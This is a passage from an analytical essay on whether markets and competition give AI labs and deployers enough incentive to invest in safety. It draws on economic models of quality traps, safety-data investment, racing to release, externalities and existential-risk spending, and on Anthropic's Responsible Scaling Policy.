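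It is encouraging that one crude but truthful score helped people as much as it did. But a lemon with a high score looked exactly like a good system. A real seller would have a reason to raise its score and little reason to improve anything the score didn't measure. The experiment doesn't directly show how sellers would respond, because Erlei and colleagues fixed prices and quality in advance.

The results apply only partly to corporate buyers. A company chooses among a few well-known labs, can run a pilot, and keeps using the same model for months. It is also unlikely to face a choice between systems that are right 90% and 15% of the time. But the participants learned the right answer after every decision, which made quality easier for them to judge than it is for a company. Erlei and colleagues also warn that safety is harder to measure and explain than accuracy, so buyers might underestimate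 risks even with full disclosure.

### Two providers choose how reliable to be

Quality was given in the experiment, but in a model by Zhang and colleagues, two competing providers first choose whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality AI model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to develop and run.

A high-quality provider can then pay for certification, which here means any truthful evidence of reliability, such as an outside audit. Only some customers understand this evidence. The rest ignore reliability when they choose, but still benefit from it if they buy the better product. Finally, the two providers set their prices. Customers also have other reasons to prefer one provider, such as how well it fits their existing software, so a better product doesn't win over everyone.

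Both providers can settle on high quality if the high-quality model is cheap enough to develop, and on low quality if it is expensive enough. At intermediate costs, the outcome depends on other conditions. One provider may sell a reliable model at a premium while the other sells a cheaper one, or both may end up with the same quality, high or low, because neither gains by switching alone.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that, for some development costs, both providers offer low quality even though society would be better off if one offered high quality. They call this a quality trap.

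Some invented numbers show how large the trap can be. Suppose better reliability is worth $12 to each customer. The high-quality model costs $3 more per customer to run, and its slowness costs each customer $1, so its net benefit is $8 per customer. If the two models were equally good, a customer with the strongest preference for one provider would need a $10 discount to switch. For simplicity, neither provider spends anything on certification.

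The table shows the highest development cost that a provider would accept if its rival offered low quality, and the highest cost at which society would still benefit. Both figures are per customer in the whole market.

| Customers who understand the evidence | Highest cost the provider would accept | Highest cost worth paying for society |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | $3.86 |
| 50% | $0.69 | $4.26 |
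| 100% | $3.02 | $4.89 |

If development costs $2 per customer and half the customers understand the evidence, both providers choose low quality, and society misses out on a net gain of about $2.26 per customer. If only a quarter of customers understand the evidence, neither provider would offer the better model even if it cost nothing to develop, because customers would value its reliability at only $3 on average, less than the $4 of extra running costs and slowness.

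Zhang and colleagues blame the trap on customers' limited understanding, which explains much of it, but a gap remains even when everyone understands the evidence (bottom row). The provider must keep its price low enough to win customers from its rival, so customers keep part of the benefit and the provider earns less than the improvement is worth.

The model may be too pessimistic about corporate buyers. It covers a single round of sales, so providers have no reputation to protect. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that reputations form slowly when users can't diagnose errors. That is reasonable for silent errors, but a bank that counts the everyday errors it finds can reward a more reliable lab when it renews its contract. The model also assumes that reliability always makes the product slower and more expensive to run, but some reliability improvements make it more useful in ways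 customers notice immediately.

However, a company's resources don't guarantee that it will reward reliability. Zhang and colleagues point out that the person who buys an AI system, the person who uses it and the person harmed by its mistakes are often different people. A purchasing manager may understand an audit and still choose the cheaper model if another department deals with the errors.

They also note that cheap, unreliable AI is not a market failure in itself, because someone drafting a birthday message may sensibly prefer it. The problem arises when people use the same model for something important, such as medical advice, and can't check the answer.

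## Does competition raise or lower spending on safety?

In Zhang and colleagues' model, competition held quality down because a provider had to pass much of the benefit of a better product on to customers to win them from its rival. But competition can also make firms more careful, since a firm whose product fails may lose customers to a rival. The balance between these effects may differ between deployers, which compete to sell products built on a lab's model, and labs, which compete to have the best model and to release it first.

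### Several deployers, one lab

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one lab that sells the same model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Training on more safety data makes such mistakes rarer. The lab can collect this data for everyone, or each agency can collect its own.

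The game has four stages:

1. The lab chooses how much safety data to collect.
2. Each deployer bargains with the lab over its fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Everyone maximises their own profit at each stage and foresees how the others will respond. Before fees, a deployer's cost per unit sold is

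*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

The symbols mean the following:

- *k* is the number of data points the deployer collects.
- *n* is the number the lab collects, plus one to represent the model's baseline safety.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's general data transfers to the deployer's task. If it is 0.5, 10,000 of the lab's data points are worth 100 of the deployer's own.
- *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce.
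- β measures how fast that cost falls. If it is 1, doubling the data halves the cost.
- *a* covers all other costs, including accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

Two more quantities determine what the deployer does. Each of its data points costs λ, and its profit falls by *A* dollars when its unit cost rises by a dollar. It keeps adding data until the last point saves exactly what it costs, which happens when

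βb*A*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^(β+1) = λ

Solving for *k* gives the deployer's choice:

k* = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ), where kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So *k*ₘ is the total amount of safety data each deployer wants for its product. If the lab provides less than that, the deployer makes up the difference; otherwise, the deployer adds nothing.

### Deployers compete on safety

Competition enters through *A*. If there are *m* deployers and each sells *Q* units, Tsoy's formula is

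*A* = *Q* × 2(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/((2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1)))

where γ is the substitutability of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, *A* is about 1.41*Q*. A deployer that cuts its unit cost by a cent therefore gains 1.41 cents for each unit it sells. Its four rivals together lose 1.03 cents because it takes business from them, so the industry gains only 0.38 cents. Customers gain another 0.81 cents through lower prices.

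The deployer ignores its rivals' losses, so it buys more safety data than would maximise the firms' joint profit. With β = 1, *k*ₘ is proportional to the square root of *A*, so it is about √(1.41/0.385) = 1.9 times the level that maximises joint profit. It is also about 1.09 times the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare (profits plus customers' benefit from the products they buy).

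The table repeats the calculation for other markets. The last column compares the amount of safety data behind each product with the amount in a two-deployer market, with everything else held constant.

| Deployers | Substitutability | Level chosen ÷ level best for industry profit | Level chosen ÷ level best for market welfare | Level chosen (top row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 100 |
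| 5 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 80 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 3.70 | 1.23 | 47 |

Competition makes deployers spend more than they would jointly choose, but it doesn't necessarily make products safer. With 20 deployers, each product has less than half the safety data it would have with two, because a deployer with a small market share has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of data.

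### Why the lab invests less

The lab bears no accident costs in the main model. It invests in safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI system, and it captures only part of what they gain.

Suppose five deployers each want 200 data points behind their product. Their own data costs $40 a point, the lab's costs $1, and ρ is 0.5. The lab charges a flat subscription and gets half the gains from each deal (a bargaining power of 0.5). The table compares the lab's most profitable choice with the one that would be cheapest for everyone together.

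| | Lab maximises its own profit | Lab and deployers coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Data points the lab collects | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Worth to each deployer, in its own data points | 50 | 100 |
| Data points each deployer adds | 150 | 100 |
| Total spending on safety data | $32,500 | $30,000 |

Moving from 2,500 data points to 10,000 would cost the lab $7,500 and save the deployers $10,000. But the lab negotiates its fees after it has spent the money, so it would recover only half of the $10,000 and lose $2,500. It therefore stops at 2,500 points, a quarter of the coordinated amount. With subscription fees, the lab generally collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the coordinated amount, where φ is its bargaining power. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem because the deployers would jointly be willing to pay for the extra data, but their separate negotiations don't lead them to do so.

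Frontier labs earn much of their revenue from usage fees, and charging by the token makes the lab's incentive even weaker. A fee that adds a cent to a deployer's unit cost reduces the deployer's profit by 1.41 cents per unit, for the same reason that saving a cent adds 1.41. The lab can therefore collect less of the gain. With a substitutability of 0.8, it would collect only about an eighth of the coordinated amount.

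In both columns of the table, though, each product ends up with 200 points' worth of safety. As long as deployers are still adding their own data, the lab's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the products less safe.

But when the lab has many deployers, its data helps all of them and it collects a fee from each, so it may invest so much in data that they add none of their own. In the example, this would take at most 20 deployers. If the lab still invests too little at that point, nobody makes up the difference. With a very large number of deployers, bargaining power of 0.5, substitutability of 0.8, β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the lab would collect about 89% of the data that maximises market welfare if it charged subscriptions, and about 63% if it charged by the token.

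### How far to trust these results

Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the results don't show whether deployers would pay to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds it in an appendix, and it can easily reverse the finding that deployers do too much. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, their 9% excess disappears once the uncompensated harm that safety data could prevent reaches about 22% of their own preventable accident costs. If that harm equals those costs, deployers reach only about 80% of the best level. These figures assume that more data could prevent all of the harm to consumers. If some of it is unavoidable, there is also an opposing effect, because a safer model lowers costs,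 which raises sales and therefore the number of unavoidable accidents. Deployers also have no commercial reason to count harm to people who aren't customers.

In another appendix, the lab is liable for accidents. Moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the lab doesn't change how much anyone invests, because the lab passes the cost on through higher fees. New liability raises investment if more data can prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages investment.

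A more basic problem is that the deployers in Tsoy's model know what accidents cost them and how much they would gain from more data. This is plausible for a travel agency whose customers complain about bad advice, but much less so for silent errors, and it is false for hidden goals. The accident costs also include regulatory penalties, so market demand isn't the deployers' only reason to take care.

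### When deployers don't fill the gap

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a similar supply chain and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In the simplest version of their model, a lab brings a product to some level of safety, then a single deployer raises it further. The two firms share revenue that is proportional to the final safety level. Each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution.

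If the two firms split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in $1, each firm contributes 0.25 units and earns about $0.19. The final level of safety is 0.5 units.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below its current level of safety. The lab can now contribute nothing, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 even without its help. The deployer still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and the lab's profit rises to about $0.25. The rule has made the product slightly less safe. With this equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.375 reduces it by a quarter.

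Safety doubles and both profits rise by a third under a stronger rule that requires the lab to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1. Each firm then contributes 0.5 and earns $0.25. The firms couldn't achieve this by agreement, because each pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only half the revenue, so each would be tempted to do less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

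Tsoy finds that weak rules do not backfire in this way. The two models differ in how the deployer responds when there is no regulation and the lab cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the whole shortfall, so the lab gains nothing from a weak rule that only requires what deployers would do anyway. In the simple version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount whatever the lab does, and only a rule makes it add more.

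Both papers are purely theoretical, so which one applies depends on whose assumption fits the particular safety problem. A travel agency can probably stop its chatbot from giving legal advice, but it can't examine a closed model's internal workings for hidden goals. If the lab skips that work, competition among deployers won't replace it.

### The customer a lab can't afford to lose

A lab might still underinvest even if its customers knew everything about its product and it didn't have to bargain with them. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence analysed a seller that chooses both price and quality. The price reflects what the product is worth to the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy it, but not how much the other customers value quality.

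Suppose a lab charges 1,000 subscribers $20 a month. For 600 casual users, the service is worth exactly $20, and better safety would add $1. For 400 professionals, it is worth $30, and better safety would add $10. The improvement costs $3,000 a month and would be worth $4,600 to the subscribers, so it is worth making.

But if the lab raises its price by more than $1, it loses the casual users, and a $1 increase brings in only $1,000 to cover a $3,000 cost. It could charge $40 and keep only the professionals, but its revenue would fall from $20,000 to $16,000. It therefore leaves the service as it is. If the casual users had cared more about safety than the professionals, the same reasoning could have led the lab to provide too much safety.

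Labs can partly avoid this problem by charging different customers different prices. A bank can negotiate its own contract, and a lab can sell a more careful service at a higher price. This is harder when the safeguard is trained into a model that all customers share. Competition doesn't remove the problem, because labs worry most about the customers who are most likely to switch, and those customers may care more about speed or price than the average customer does.

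### Racing to release

In an appendix, Tsoy concludes that several labs competing for the same deployers would charge lower fees but invest just as much in safety. A rival's offer improves the deployer's bargaining position without changing how much it gains from another data point. The result holds only if switching labs is costly enough for each lab to keep some profit.

But the model doesn't account for when labs release their products. Safety work often takes time, and a lab that spends two more months testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

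In an example with invented numbers, two labs are each about to release a model. Two more months of testing would save a lab $120 million in later failures and cost it $50 million in postponed sales. If only one lab tests, it also loses $200 million in sales to the other. The table shows how much a lab gains or loses compared with both releasing now.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests for two months |
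|---|---|---|
| Lab releases now | $0 | +$200m |
| Lab tests for two months | −$130m | +$70m |

Each lab does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both tested first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes real labs as facing one.

The dilemma arises because customers readily switch to the faster lab. If less than $70 million of sales moved, each lab would test even if its rival didn't. Customers who could see the benefit of the extra testing might wait for it, so customers' lack of information, which weakens demand for safety, also makes the race worse.

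There is some evidence that falling behind is expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026 after a period in which its models were relatively less useful in practice. Customers disliked several of them, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Data-retention terms and the time of year may also have contributed, so the slowdown doesn't show how much business a developer would lose from a two-month delay.

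### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy provides the best-documented example of a lab changing its commitments because of its rivals. The original version, from September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the policy let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

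Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

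This argument holds only if enough customers would switch to a rival and the rival's model is sufficiently less safe. Suppose that a lab's new model would cause 100 accidents a month, and that customers who can't get it will either wait or use a rival's model that causes twice as many accidents per customer. If 60% of them switch to the rival, holding the model back leads to 120 accidents a month instead of 100. If only 30% switch, it leads to 60. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of how many customers would switch or how much less safe the rival's model would be. Its argument also includes longer-term effects, such as the company's influence on research and policy, which are even harder to measure.

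Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

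An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only as long as it believes it has the lead.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary to do so.
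- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these includes a promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a delay would be most expensive. The appendix was still part of Anthropic's policy in July 2026, according to the contents page of version 3.4.

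Anthropic also says that rivalry has improved safety in some ways. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own first safety policy, and that some companies introduced similar filters to block help with biological weapons, which is the kind of "race to the top" it had hoped for. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But copying a policy is cheaper than delaying a product, and Anthropic says that even its own stronger safeguards, introduced in May 2025, came at a reasonable cost. These examples suggest that competing labs will adopt affordable safeguards, but they don't show that customers were the reason or that labs would accept a long delay.

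### Slowing down together

By June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had argued in a post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages labs from cooperating on safety. An agreement to delay products could resemble the deals between competitors that such law exists to prevent.

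The idea has support at other labs. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down in September, and that major developers backed the call. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as committing the company only to giving outside evaluators a place inside it. Anthropic considers the rest of the plan useful only if the whole industry takes part. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, a process that worries many supporters of a slowdown.

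Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that says it will slow down only if everyone else does faces a real constraint or is making an excuse. Some sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* think a pause is unworkable, and the article notes that Anthropic made its June call days after confidentially filing to go public.

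Even under competition, labs sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly in the spring of 2026 because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reports. But in both cases the danger was concrete and immediate, which gave the company a strong reason of its own to act, so they are weaker evidence of how labs will handle risks that are still uncertain.

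Commercial rivalry is only part of Amodei's case against stopping. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. A domestic rule could stop American labs from taking one another's customers during a delay. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China,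 so such a rule would probably not be enough without an international agreement.

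## Who bears the harms that the buyer does not?

Competition rewards labs for the safety that customers want, which may do little for people who aren't customers. In the earlier example of a $30 million safeguard, informing the customers was enough to protect everyone because half the harm fell on them. It would not be enough if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

### A safeguard that mostly protects strangers

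Suppose the safeguard still costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, but now only $5 million of that harm falls on customers, who can see $2 million of it and can't see the other $3 million. The remaining $25 million falls on outsiders. The table shows the most the safeguard could be worth to the lab.

| | Half the harm on outsiders (earlier example) | Most of the harm on outsiders |
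|---|---|---|
| Market as it stands | $6m | $2m |
| Customers fully informed | $15m | $5m |
| Lab answers for outsiders, customers uninformed | $21m | $27m |
| Both | $30m | $30m |

Even with perfect information, customers will now pay only $5 million for the safeguard, so the lab still doesn't build it, and society still misses out on a net $20 million.

Customers might also care about strangers. Suppose the lab has a million customers, and each would give $8 to have the outsiders protected. Together with the $5 million, that makes $13 million, more than enough. But each customer decides alone whether to pay extra or switch to a cheaper rival, and one customer in a million has almost no effect on what the lab builds. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, similarly argues that everyone might prefer a town where all bakeries are quiet and still buy cheaper bread from a noisy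 one.

The outsiders could in principle pay the lab for the safeguard themselves, since it is worth $25 million to them. According to the essay, a bakery and its few neighbours can often strike such a bargain. Bargaining becomes impractical when the harm covers a city, and harder still when the harm is global, delayed and disputed, as the largest AI risks are. The people a fraudster will target next year don't know they will be targeted, so they can't make a joint offer.

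### Who the outsiders are

Bengio and colleagues call harm to third parties a typical market failure. They think companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and say it is unclear how well existing liability law would deal with such harm.

Victims of cyberattacks are the best-documented group. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that the attackers used Anthropic's programming tool in the campaign and took the records from four organisations. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. Of these, 177 date from 2026 (up to 17 November), compared with 80 in all of 2025. The site counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from closer attention. Some of the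 attackers would have managed without AI, so a lab could have prevented only part of the damage.

A fully informed buyer may even prefer the more harmful product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images made without the victim's consent. They say AI misuse of this kind is well documented, although systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. Someone who wants such an image will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and the victim bears the psychological and social harm.

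Deployers can have the same problem without meaning any harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, mentions people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. That algorithm was not a frontier model, but an office that buys one for similar work would face similar incentives. Suppose a missed fraud costs the office $5,000, while a false accusation costs it $200 in staff time and costs the accused person $10,000.

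| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 40 | 30 |
| Innocent people accused | 100 | 300 |
| Cost to the office | $220,000 | $210,000 |
| Cost to innocent people | $1 million | $3 million |

An office that knows all these figures and looks only at its own budget will choose Model B. The office saves $10,000, and the people it wrongly accuses lose another $2 million.

More broadly, Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers how AI could harm the company's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. Chakravorti has worked with Oxfam to compile a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm. Some of the harm comes from making a model rather than using it. For example, one Kenyan worker had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

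A less obvious externality arises when many services rely on the same model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. If ten hospitals in a city each use a different AI model, and each model fails independently one day in a thousand, there will practically always be a hospital nearby that can take patients. If they all use the same model, all ten will lose it together about once every three years. Each hospital's model fails equally often in both cases, so no hospital has a reason to pay for variety. Bengio and colleagues add that separately developed models may also share weaknesses, in which case buying from different labs would help less.

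Catastrophic risk is different because customers would be among the victims. Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also concedes that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Even a customer who takes the warning seriously has little reason to pay more for a safer model, because one subscription hardly changes the risk and nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

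Some effects on outsiders are good. A model that helps a programmer fix a security hole protects people who never paid for the model, and a filter that blocks the programmer along with the hackers removes that protection. A safeguard's net benefit to outsiders is therefore the harm it prevents to them minus any benefits it blocks.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

A lab may also be unable to keep the benefits of its own safety research to itself. A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A published method for training safer models comes close, since any lab can copy it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits. Each company may also do less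 safety work in the hope of using what others produce.

Suppose a new method costs $12 million to develop and would save each of four labs $5 million in failures. Together the labs would save $20 million, but a lab that developed the method alone and published it would lose $7 million. So all four may wait for another lab to do it. A lab might go ahead if it were large enough to save more than $12 million itself. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, which might pay for AI safety in their own interest and protect others too.

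Labs can also keep a method secret. This helps them only if customers notice the difference, and it leaves the other labs' users unprotected.

Free copying has an advantage, though. If one lab develops the method out of conscience or to attract researchers, it records a $7 million loss, but the four labs together are $8 million better off, before counting any benefit to outsiders. Developing the method separately would have cost them $48 million in total. A lab's private return can therefore be much smaller than the total benefit of its safety research, and a modest industry-wide budget may buy more protection than its size suggests. I think this is a good reason not to judge safety by spending alone, but it doesn't give a profit-seeking lab any more reason to spend the $12 million.

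The advantage is also smaller when copying is expensive or risky. Rivals still have to adapt a method to their own models and pay to run it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so sharing it can spread dangerous abilities. But a lab can charge more for a more capable model, which gives it a stronger commercial reason to do this kind of research.

### When one firm's accident hurts its rivals

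An accident at one lab could damage trust in all of them. If an accident cost the lab $100 million and its rivals another $90 million, the lab would ignore its rivals' losses when deciding how careful to be.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) looked for this effect in the American chemical industry by tracking firms' share prices for five days after accidents at other firms. Before the deadly 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a firm worth $10 billion. The drop became negligible after the industry began a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in late 1989.

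Responsible Care was something of a public good. After it began, accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members' own share prices were no better protected than non-members'. Barnett and King note that earlier studies of several such schemes found no evidence that they curbed members' harmful practices. An industry may therefore be able to repair its reputation without becoming much safer.

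In *Penalties for industrial accidents*, McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022) studied BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. They estimate that the accident cut BP's reputation by about half, and it had not recovered by the end of 2017. But according to Newswise's *2010 Deepwater Horizon accident did not harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022), the study found no significant loss in BP's stock returns beyond the first year and no evidence of damage to other oil and gas firms.

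AI labs may resemble the chemical firms more closely. Barnett and King argue that firms share a reputation when outsiders can't tell them apart. Buyers can't tell which labs' models have hidden goals, and labs use similar training methods, so a serious failure at one would be a reason to worry about the others. But if a model makes an ordinary bookkeeping error, a rival lab may benefit by gaining the customers who leave.

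A shared reputation weakens each lab's reason to be careful but gives the industry a reason to act together. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up an institute to regulate themselves. Its founding chairman said each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

### How much should society spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much society should spend on the largest of these risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats society as one person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The person chooses the spending *x* that maximises

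*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the well-being from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of life afterwards, and β is the weight on the future. Jones assumes that

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well spending works. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

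In the main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how this result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Main case | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (if 0.5%) | 23.2% (if 2%) |
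| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 5.9% (if 20%) | 20.8% (if 80%) |
| Share of this removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 7.2% (if 20%) | 12.5% (if 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10m | 8.3% (if $5m) | 20.2% (if $15m) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (if 5) | 10.2% (if 20) |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year and "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

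These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $56,000 for a year's consumption. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption.

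Dividing the value of life by ten fixes the units, and optimal spending in the main case then falls to zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Those risks are in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even at a 1% risk, optimal spending would be about 2.7% of GDP if society also counted the lives of one future generation. So spending at least 1% of GDP can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher than in the main case or society gives some weight to people not yet born.

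A more basic objection is that nobody knows the right assumptions. An article in DT Next describes Jones's figures for the risk as "estimates, or guesstimates". The effect of spending may be even harder to estimate, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. The simulations don't solve this problem, because Jones also had to choose the ranges, so the third of runs that ended at zero doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. Jones told Gilson that the exact number is unknowable, but that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action.

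Buyers have little reason to fund the right amount of safety research, whatever that amount is. An American who paid $1,000 towards it would receive only about one 340-millionth of the protection it gave the country. Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly" inefficient, and raises the possibility of funding safety research with a tax on the specialised chips that run AI.

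## What do corporate buyers ask for, and what do their contracts give them?

A company that buys a model has little reason to pay for everyone else's protection, but it has reasons to protect itself. It also has engineers, lawyers and a purchasing department, which most consumers lack. Companies should therefore be the buyers most likely to get labs to provide more reliability and safety.

### How a company buys a model

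Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims and expects to pay a lab $2 million a year. It starts with a shortlist. A large firm or public body may send several sellers a request for proposals, which describes what the buyer needs and lists questions for them to answer.

Even drawing up a shortlist takes work for buyers. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. They complained of "an abundance of options" with "similar messaging". *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) adds that some sellers relabel old chatbots as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The research firm Gartner calls this "agent washing".

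The insurer's security staff then send a questionnaire about where its data will go, who can read it and what happens after a breach. Labs prepare for these questions. Anthropic keeps a page of documents for customers' security, legal and procurement teams, including outside audits of its security controls. A seller without such documents can lose time. Data-Mania's *The Enterprise-Readiness Stack*, a marketing blog post for AI start-ups, puts the delay at four to eight weeks, which is at best a rough guide.

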